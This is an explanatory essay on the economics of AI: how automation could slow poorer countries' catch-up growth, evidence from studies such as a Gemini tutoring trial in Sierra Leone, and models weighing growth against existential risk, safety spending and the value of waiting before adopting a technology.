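Most of the evidence on AI and jobs comes from rich countries. Poor countries face a further risk, because the most successful of them grew richer by selling what low-wage workers produced. If machines could do those workers' jobs more cheaply, the gap between rich and poor countries might stop closing.

Trammell and Patel note that for about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Rich countries need new technology to grow, while poor ones can import equipment and methods that already exist. If output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker, a country with a 27th of its neighbour's capital per worker produces a third as much per worker, but an extra machine adds nine times as much output there. The actual difference in returns is usually far smaller, because poor countries often lack skilled workers,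 reliable power or dependable courts.

South Korea shows how exports can speed this up. About half a century ago, foreign advisers told it to concentrate on growing rice, but it built factories instead. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes cheap manufactured exports as the route by which much of East Asia developed. These exports brought in jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and technical knowledge at the same time, and countries then moved on to more complex goods.

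### When machines compete with cheap labour

Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to weaken this route by making cheap labour less valuable. In their model, a poor country exports labour-intensive goods, and the world combines them with capital. World output is

*Y* = *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is capital's share of income. A new technology lets machines take over some tasks, which raises *a*. Output rises, but workers receive a smaller share of it. In units where firms adopt the technology once *K*/*L* exceeds 1, a small rise in *a* lowers wages if *K*/*L* is below *e*^(1/(1 − *a*)), which is about 4.5 when *a* is one third.

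Suppose *K*/*L* is 2 for the whole world and *a* rises from one third to one half. The effect on each country depends on how much capital its people own.

| Capital owned per worker | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.71 | −16% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | −6% |
| 2 (world average) | 1.26 | 1.41 | +12% |
| 6 | 2.10 | 2.83 | +35% |

Any country with less than about half the average capital per worker becomes poorer, even though the world becomes richer.

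These are short-run results. Higher returns lead people to build more machines, which raises wages again. If capital and labour are the only inputs, and savers require the same return as before, workers eventually end up better off. But production also needs skills, land and minerals, and the people who have them may take the gains instead. If machines can fully replace workers, wages cannot rise above the cost of a machine that does the same job.

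There is some evidence that machines in rich countries can hurt workers elsewhere. The economist Marius Faber found that American robots reduced employment in the Mexican areas most exposed to competition from them. Korinek and Stiglitz cite Lant Pritchett's argument that limits on migration keep unskilled wages high in rich countries, which gives firms there too much reason to automate. A machine that was worth inventing only because American wages are high may then spread cheaply to countries where labour is plentiful.

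Korinek and Stiglitz see a serious risk that catch-up could be "arrested, perhaps even reversed" in many countries, but they think China has changed enough to be among the winners. They want governments to encourage technology that makes workers more useful. Korinek acknowledges in a Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI* (2026), that steering technology this way becomes less effective as labour matters less to the economy.

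A gap between rich and poor countries is harder to reverse than an equally large gap within a democracy. A government can tax people in its own country who gain from new technology and compensate those who lose, but no institution can do this between countries. A garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to a machine also can't vote in the country where the machine's owners live.

### If income depended only on capital

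Trammell and Patel consider the limiting case of full automation. An extra machine then adds about as much to output in a rich country as in a poor one, so poor countries no longer tend to grow faster. Income per person stays roughly proportional to the capital per person that each country had at the start. The country with a 27th of its neighbour's capital would have a 27th of its neighbour's income, instead of a third.

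The poorer country could still grow quickly. If both countries grew by 10 percent a year, the poorer one would reach its neighbour's starting income in about 35 years. With today's threefold gap and growth of 2 percent, that would take about 55 years. The end of catch-up growth would therefore leave relative incomes unchanged, but it wouldn't necessarily keep anyone poor in absolute terms.

Automated factories would not need educated workers nearby, so companies could build them in poor countries. But producing more in a country does not necessarily raise its people's income. If foreigners owned the factory and it employed nobody, the country would receive only rent and whatever tax it could collect from a business that can easily move.

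Oil, metals and sunny land could be worth more in an automated economy. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states for their energy. However, natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. If a country had a tenth of the world's resources and foreigners owned half of them, it would receive 0.25 percent of world income from its resources.

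The 5 percent share may eventually rise. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, if machines fully replace workers, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel also expect the share to rise towards 100 percent eventually, once robots and solar panels fill the available land, but they think it could stay low for a long time. AI might also shift demand between resources. A country that sells oil to buy food would suffer badly if AI helped the world use less oil, while an exporter of rare earth metals might do well.

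### Doctors, teachers and farm advice

One argument that AI could speed up development is that many people in poor countries have little access to expert help. In a district with no radiologist, an AI system that reads chest X-rays provides a service people didn't have before, even if in London it may compete with radiologists. Korinek and Stiglitz see similar promise in farming, where AI could tailor advice to local soil and weather, and online markets could reduce the power of middlemen who underpay farmers. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), describes tools already in use for crop pests, irrigation and medical diagnosis.

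AI prices are falling fast, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce dependence on a few American companies. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an advanced model with less computing power than its rivals reportedly needed. It also cites M-Pesa, a phone service that let Kenyans send and save money without a bank branch. Kenya skipped a stage that rich countries had gone through, and a wider digital economy grew around the service.

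However, access does not guarantee heavy use. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* estimates that 1.2 billion people use AI, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. In some rich countries two thirds of people use it, but in many low-income countries the figure is close to 5 percent. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found a similar pattern for earlier technologies. Newer technologies reached poor countries after shorter delays, but people there used them much less intensively than people in rich countries did.

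### The tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial in Sierra Leone that tested whether AI could help where qualified teachers are scarce. The trial included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers prepared these lessons, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teachers then led a discussion. The other classes had ordinary lessons, though their teachers received the same training.

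After about 15 hours of use, scores in the Gemini classes had risen by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is high partly because students in these countries usually progress slowly, by roughly 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

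Stronger students gained more. Each standard deviation of initial ability added 0.195 to the effect, which implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a student one below. Google and Fab AI suspect that poor reading, low motivation and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker students back.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true average effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, although it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests. The trial compared ordinary lessons with a package of devices, pair work and AI, so it cannot isolate Gemini's effect, and nobody yet knows whether the gains last. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economics trials, only 1,423 students were in the balanced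 panel, and the data are not public.

The result is still encouraging, because teachers used the system more than the researchers had asked them to. But better schooling helps a country catch up mainly by making its workers more productive. If machines replaced most workers, education would remain valuable in itself but would do much less to raise incomes.

### Estimates for the next decade

Cerutti and colleagues modelled a less extreme future, in which AI raises productivity but does not replace labour altogether. They start from an assumed productivity gain in a benchmark country and adjust it for every other country:

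gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. It is about 60 percent in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a country can freely obtain AI technology. The three are multiplied together, so a country with full access but half the benchmark's exposure and half its preparedness gets a quarter of the productivity gain. The IMF's model of the world economy then turns these gains into changes in GDP.

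| Region | GDP gain after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The American gain is twice that of low-income countries, but the effect on the income gap is modest. Even in the high case, American income rises by 2.6 percent relative to theirs over ten years, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year. A poor country that would otherwise have grown one percentage point a year faster than the United States would still catch up, but at about three quarters of the speed.

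Restricted access to chips and models would make this worse. When Cerutti and colleagues assume that this halves the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging markets other than China, the American GDP gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Raising each poorer country's preparedness to the best level in its group narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

These estimates probably miss some of the benefits and some of the harm. Exposure counts only the jobs people already have, so it leaves out the help AI could give a village that has no doctor. The model also leaves out unemployment and the shift of income from labour to capital that Korinek and Stiglitz fear AI could cause. Other projections are much larger. Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* reports that the World Trade Organization expects AI to raise world GDP by 12 to 13 percent by 2040,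 and the gap between countries to widen if governments do nothing.

UNCTAD's figures suggest that the profits might go to companies in developed countries and China. In 2022, 100 companies carried out 40 percent of the world's business-funded research and development, and China was the only developing country with any of them. The evidence on jobs is less clear. By one measure in the UNCTAD report, AI could automate 18 percent of jobs in low-income countries and assist workers in 8 percent. Generative AI alone, by a second measure, has more potential to assist workers than to automate their jobs, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Estimates of whether AI would help or replace workers there depend heavily on how researchers classify the workers' tasks.

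UNDP's report focuses on Asia and the Pacific, where average income in the richest country is about 200 times that in the poorest. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for the region, distinguishes two dangers in *The Next Great Divergence*, a presentation of the report. Poor countries may lack the skills and equipment to benefit from AI, and they may lack the money to protect people it harms. At most a quarter of the region's urban residents and fewer than a fifth of its rural residents can use basic spreadsheet functions.

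UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) says AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth, so it does not predict stagnation. It also warns that young people are already faring worse in jobs exposed to AI, but its evidence is American payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The report makes a good case that countries are unequally prepared for AI, but it does not measure a divergence caused by AI.

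### Sharing the gains across borders

Some proposals, such as free computing time, training and public datasets, would help people in poor countries use AI, while others would give them income or ownership. A public dataset of speech in a local language, for example, could make AI tutors useful to children who don't speak English. But if a foreign company runs the tutor, the profits still go abroad, and whoever provides the computing power can withdraw it. Training is more durable, but it raises incomes only while employers need those skills.

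Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest letting poor countries use inventions for free before their patents expire elsewhere. Inventors earn most of their money in rich countries, so they would lose little. This would help less with AI models that companies keep on their own servers, because poor countries could not copy them.

Taxing rights would bring in public revenue. Multinational companies can now shift profits through the prices that their branches charge one another. Korinek and Stiglitz favour dividing a company's worldwide profit among countries by a formula, and the choice of formula would affect how much each country collects. Suppose an AI company earns a profit of $100 billion, and a poor country has 5 percent of its users but only 1 percent of its sales. With a 25 percent tax, the country would collect $250 million if the formula used sales and $1.25 billion if it used the number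 of users.

Rich countries have little reason to accept the second formula. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed in principle to shift some taxing rights to the countries where customers live, but they missed their 2024 deadline for signing the treaty. Poor countries also have little say over AI rules. By the end of 2024, 118 countries had joined none of seven major international AI initiatives, according to UNCTAD. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend that developing countries set up a joint competition authority, because many large technology companies are worth more than a single country's annual output.

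Direct transfers could reach people soonest. In the IMF paper's high case, AI adds nearly 4 percent to world output after ten years, or more than $4 trillion a year in today's economy. A tenth of that, about $400 billion, would be roughly twice what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. It would provide about $570 a year for each of the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries. The obstacle is political, and Trammell and Patel call hopes for international redistribution "even more utopian" than hopes for a global tax on capital.

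These measures would support different parts of the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030.

| Measure | What people receive | Who could take it away | Goals it would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Use of AI | The provider | Health, education, infrastructure |
| Training and public datasets | Use of AI, and wages while skills are in demand | Almost nobody, once people have them | Education, decent work |
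| Taxing rights | Public revenue | Governments that leave the agreement | Reduced inequality, and public services that the revenue funds |
| Cash transfers | Private income | The donor | Ending poverty and hunger |
| Company shares | Ownership and dividends | Governments or courts where the company is based | Reduced inequality |

With the deadline so close, services and cash would do more to meet the goals than shares would. If a donor gave a poor country $100 million of computing power, its clinics and schools could use all of it within a few years. The same amount in shares yielding 4 percent would pay only $4 million a year. But the shares could keep paying after the computers wore out, even if nobody abroad wanted to buy the work of the country's people.

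## How much risk of catastrophe are the gains worth?

All of these estimates of AI's gains assume that people survive to enjoy them. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Jones had asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much of this risk would be worth accepting for faster growth.

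### When to switch AI off

Jones imagines a planner who can switch on a powerful AI for *T* years and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and humanity faces a constant annual chance *d* of extinction. Consumption ends up *e*^(*gT*) times as high as before, and humanity survives with probability *e*^(−*dT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant forever.

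Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being that people get from consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. The planner wants to make *e*^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*) as large as possible, and should stop when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*d*

where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. By the usual American estimates a year of life is worth about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio today is roughly 6.

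Suppose *g* is 10 percent and *d* is 1 percent. One more year of AI adds $4,000 to a person's consumption in every later year. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing each of those years. A year of life is worth $240,000, so the expected loss is $2,400 a year, and the planner should keep going because the gain is larger. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and the planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If *d* is 2 percent, the expected loss is $4,800 from the start, which is more than the gain, so the planner should never switch AI on.

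With *d* at 1 percent, the stopping point depends on how risk-averse people are.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner use a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that value, Jones's formula gives about eight years of AI, which would slightly more than double consumption and carry an 8 percent risk.

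### Why the curvature of utility matters so much

Risk aversion here measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if risk aversion is 1, and a quarter as much if it is 2.

Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level, and scale well-being so that life today is worth 6 and death is worth 0. Well-being is then 6 + log *c* if risk aversion is 1, and 7 − 1/*c* if it is 2. A 55-fold rise in consumption lifts well-being to 10 if risk aversion is 1, but only to 6.98 if it is 2. If people have a 67 percent chance of surviving to enjoy that rise, the gamble is worth 6.7 in the first case, which is better than a certain 6, and 4.7 in the second, which is much worse. People with a risk aversion of 2 already have most of the well-being that consumption can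 give them; as Jones (2025) remarks in a set of slides, nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

Logarithmic utility also has strange consequences. If AI were half as dangerous, with *d* at 0.5 percent, the planner would run it for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50 percent. If AI could deliver infinite consumption, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who study such choices assume risk aversion above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a similar divide in a model where the danger grows with consumption. When risk aversion is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

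Jones's first model also exaggerates the case for AI by assuming that the economy stops growing when AI is off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) added ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and found that, with nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15.

### Longer lives

In a second version of Jones's model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI permanently, and adopting it means accepting a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for three kinds of benefit.

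| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate matters more than infinite wealth for people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year in addition to the 1 percent death rate, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/0.02, or 50, times its annual value. If the death rate falls to 0.5 percent, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67, times its annual value. People could accept a 25 percent chance of losing this longer future and be no worse off than before. Higher consumption raises the acceptable risk by a few more percentage points.

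At these levels of risk aversion, the researchers' median estimates of 5 and 10 percent are too high if AI only makes people richer, but well below the acceptable risk if it also doubles their lifespans. The decision therefore depends heavily on what AI could do for medicine. Jones assumes that mortality would never fall without AI. If ordinary research could deliver some of the same gain a few decades later, the acceptable risk would be lower.

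The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

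Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery. To get the 97 percent figure, he values the thousandth extra year of life as highly as the first and compares launching immediately with never launching. In his more detailed models, however, it is often better to delay the launch for safety work.

### Rich people, poor people and who should decide

Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk, because extra consumption improves their lives more. Suppose everyone's consumption would grow by 10 percent a year and risk aversion is 2. Jones's formula then implies that someone who consumes $20,000 a year should want AI if the annual risk is below 4 percent. The limit falls to 1.7 percent at $40,000 and 0.8 percent at $80,000. With logarithmic utility, the limits would range only from 1.9 to 1.5 percent. Bostrom adds that old and sick people have less to lose and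 cannot wait long for a safer version.

A heart patient can decide for himself what risk to take, but anyone who takes a risk of extinction imposes it on everyone else. If the annual risk were 1 percent, the person on $20,000 would want AI and the person on $80,000 would not. Both could be rational, and economics alone cannot determine whose limit should count.

AI companies now largely decide how much of this risk to take. Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. They also stand to collect an unusually large share of the profits, while almost all of the potential deaths would be other people's. Their willingness to go ahead is therefore weak evidence that the risk is worth taking for everyone. Even a cautious company may continue if it thinks its rivals will. In an interview with Dave Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school, Jones called this a prisoner's dilemma,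 in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off.

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that a "solid majority of the world's population" should agree before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He expects most people to dismiss the idea of accepting a high risk of death for a chance at a very long life. Jones's model suggests that voters worldwide might accept more risk than American voters, since most are poorer, but only if they expected to share the gains. A vote would give the decision to the people who bear the risk, though it could still force that risk on a large minority.

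### How much to spend on making AI safer

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI in any case and calculates how much society should pay to reduce the danger. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

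The right amount also depends on what the money can achieve. Jones's baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Half of this risk is impossible to remove, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. If society spends a share *s* of GDP each year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*)

With a risk aversion of 2, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk of catastrophe is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. In the United States this would cost about $4.9 trillion a year. The calculation counts only the lives of people already alive.

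| Change to the baseline | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Includes one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain numbers. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the part of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent, or more than $310 billion a year in the United States, in 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 percent, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little. The spending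 would not be worthwhile if it were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if the initial risk were a tenth as large.

These results are good evidence that even a small risk of extinction can justify a large budget, but weaker evidence for any particular budget. Jones's answer depends on how much protection safety research provides, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured this. The 8.1 percent is also an average of the best choices in different imagined worlds, so it may not be the best choice for a government that doesn't know which of them it is in. Still, the newspaper DT Next puts current spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones says could be justified, so spending could increase greatly before his upper estimates matter.

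### Can faster growth reduce the total risk?

In Jones's first model, a world without AI is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead assume the world is already dangerous because of technologies such as nuclear weapons. If the annual risk depends on the current level of technology, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level. For example, spending 100 years at a level with an annual risk of 0.1 percent carries a total risk of 9.5 percent. Doubling the speed of progress cuts this to 50 years and 4.9 percent. If technology stayed at that level forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

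Growth may also make people more careful. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the annual risk can then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar theory about pollution. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion is above 1.

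They illustrate this with a simulation in which risk aversion is 1.5, technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the risk today is 0.1 percent a year. The annual risk rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. In a December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and could easily be high.

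The result applies when all technologies speed up together, including those that protect people, so it does not mean that companies should build AI faster. AI could advance faster while defences against engineered viruses, for instance, improved no faster than before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up only the risky technology reduces the chance of survival to zero.

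Going faster may not reduce the risk if the danger comes from introducing a new technology rather than from living with it. In Jones's model, total risk depends only on how far technology advances, not on how fast. If introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them one by one, slower progress could be safer.

The argument about wealth also requires governments to respond sensibly. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, objects that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear defeat. The nuclear arms race supports this objection, since the United States was among the richest countries when it built most of its warheads. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a convincing case that stopping all progress would not be safe, but they say much less about how fast AI in particular should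 advance.

### Objections to the calculations

Jones calls the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent in his first model "completely made up". Yet with logarithmic utility, the best choice is 40 years of AI at a 1 percent risk and none at 2 percent. His second model avoids assuming a risk by calculating the largest acceptable one, but applying that limit still requires an estimate of the actual risk, and estimates vary enormously. Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of it. That is well above all of Jones's limits for a risk aversion of 2 or 3, at his usual discount rate.

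The models also have one planner choosing for one typical person. In reality, competing companies and governments make the decisions, and their competition can change the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving every company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can raise or lower the chance that it ends in disaster.

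Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI offers infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, reducing the discount rate lowers Jones's limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer. Part of this increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when people live longer. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds a limit of 50 percent for doubling the length of life. Both results count a larger population as a better outcome, which many philosophers dispute.

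Jones also concedes that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases, but only extinction would prevent all future lives. Anyone who thinks this makes extinction worse should accept less risk than he calculates.

Finally, Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. For a person who consumes $40,000 a year, the highest acceptable annual risk is one sixth of the rate at which her consumption would grow. If the average grew by 10 percent but hers grew by 2 percent, her limit would be 0.3 percent instead of 1.7 percent. If labour's share of income fell so far that workers without capital became poorer, no risk of extinction would be worth taking for them unless AI also improved their health. Sharing the gains can therefore make a risk worth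 taking for people who would otherwise be right to refuse it, even though it doesn't make the AI safer.

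## When is it better to wait and learn before adopting a technology?

Jones's planner knows how dangerous AI is before deciding whether to use it, but governments don't, and they might learn more by waiting. People go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. Waiting is most likely to be worth that loss when a mistake would be impossible to undo.

### A road through a forest

Economists first worked out when to wait by studying land use, and later applied the idea to AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when to develop wild land whose future value nobody knows. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests.

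Suppose planners can build a road through a forest now or decide in ten years. Building now brings a benefit of 10 in the first decade. After that, the road will be worth either 60 or, if the forest proves valuable, minus 50. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the planners will know which one will occur by the end of the decade.

If the road is permanent, building it now is worth 10 + 30 − 25 = 15 on average. Waiting gives up the first 10, but the planners then build only if the road turns out to be worth having, so waiting is worth half of 60, or 30. If they could remove the road at no cost, building now would be worth 10 + 30 = 40, so waiting is better only because the road is permanent.

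| | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent road, planners learn | 15 | 30 |
| Removable road, planners learn | 40 | 30 |
| Permanent road, planners learn nothing | 15 | 5 |

The last row shows that permanence alone doesn't justify waiting. If the planners would know no more in ten years than they do today, they would only lose a decade of traffic by waiting. Learning raises the value of waiting from 5 to 30, a gain of 25 that Arrow and Fisher called the "quasi-option value". In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) warn against confusing this with the net advantage of waiting, which is 15 here. If the first decade's traffic were worth 30 instead of 10, the planners should build at once, even though they could never remove the road.

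This holds even if the planners don't dislike risk, because they only compare average outcomes. They go wrong if they replace the uncertain future with its average before deciding, because that ignores their ability to choose differently later. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake.

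### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A "disaster" occurs if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Every sector using it then suffers damage each year, and some can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

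Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy, and cyberattacks that disrupt production. Their model is less suited to studying extinction, because it simply subtracts damage from output.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance at the start that a disaster is coming, and that if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 would then be heading for disaster. After 20 years, it would have struck in about 13 of them, leaving 7 still heading for disaster among the 87 where nothing has happened. People who have seen no disaster by then should put the probability that one is still coming at about 8 percent.

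Let *N* and *O* be what a sector would produce this year with the new and the old technology. In the version of the model that Acemoglu and Lensman calibrate, a sector should use the new technology before any disaster if

*N* − *O* > *p* × *a* × *s* × [*O*/(*r* − *o*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *n*)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year. On the right, *p* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, *a* is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and *s* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Their product is the chance that the sector gets trapped this year.

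The terms in brackets are the losses to a trapped sector. The sector permanently loses the old technology's output and suffers damage of *d* times the new technology's output, partly offset by that output itself. Dividing a growing yearly amount by the discount rate *r* minus its growth rate (*o* for the old technology, *n* for the new) gives its present value.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a discount rate of 4 percent. The old and new technologies start out equally productive, but the old one grows at 2 percent and the new one at 2.6 percent. They also assume that half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and that damages are evenly distributed between one and five times output.

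A sector where damages are three times output should wait in year 30 but switch by year 40. With new-technology output set at 100, the old technology would produce 83.5 in year 30, so switching gains 16.5. The chance of getting trapped that year is 0.13 percent and the loss would be about 18,500, so the expected loss is 24.4, more than the gain. By year 40, the gain has grown to 21.3 and the expected loss has shrunk to 14.9.

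Applying the formula to all sectors gives the best rate of adoption.

| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors adopting, new growth 2.6% | Sectors adopting, new growth 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With growth of 2.6 percent, no sector should adopt until about year 18, and all should have adopted by about year 43. Most adoption takes place in the last 15 of those years, after people have become fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

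### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

The last column of the table shows, surprisingly, that society should take almost 60 years to fully adopt a technology that improves by 3.8 percent a year, compared with about 43 years for one that improves by 2.6 percent, even though the faster-improving technology is more valuable. Its adoption begins sooner, in about year 9, because it pulls ahead of the old technology faster, but by year 30 its adoption is lower than that of the slower-improving technology.

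The reason is that damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent annually has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the present value is 500. In year 40, the sector with damages of three times output would gain 51 by switching to the faster technology, but its expected loss would be 84.

The benefits also grow, but a sector that waits still gets nearly all of them. When growth almost cancels out discounting, output a century from now counts for nearly as much as output today, so missing a few early years makes little difference, while getting trapped with a harmful technology would do damage in every later year.

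This result depends on how damage changes as the technology improves. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth means faster adoption if damage stays constant, or if it grows but stays smaller than the new technology's output. They argue that many feared dangers of AI grow with its abilities, since a better language model also writes better disinformation.

Mass unemployment may be a weaker reason to adopt a technology slowly than harms that nobody can compensate. Machines that replace workers still produce goods, and a government could tax the machines' owners to compensate the people who lost their jobs. The damage would exceed the value of the output only if redistribution failed or if losing work harmed people in ways that money couldn't repair.

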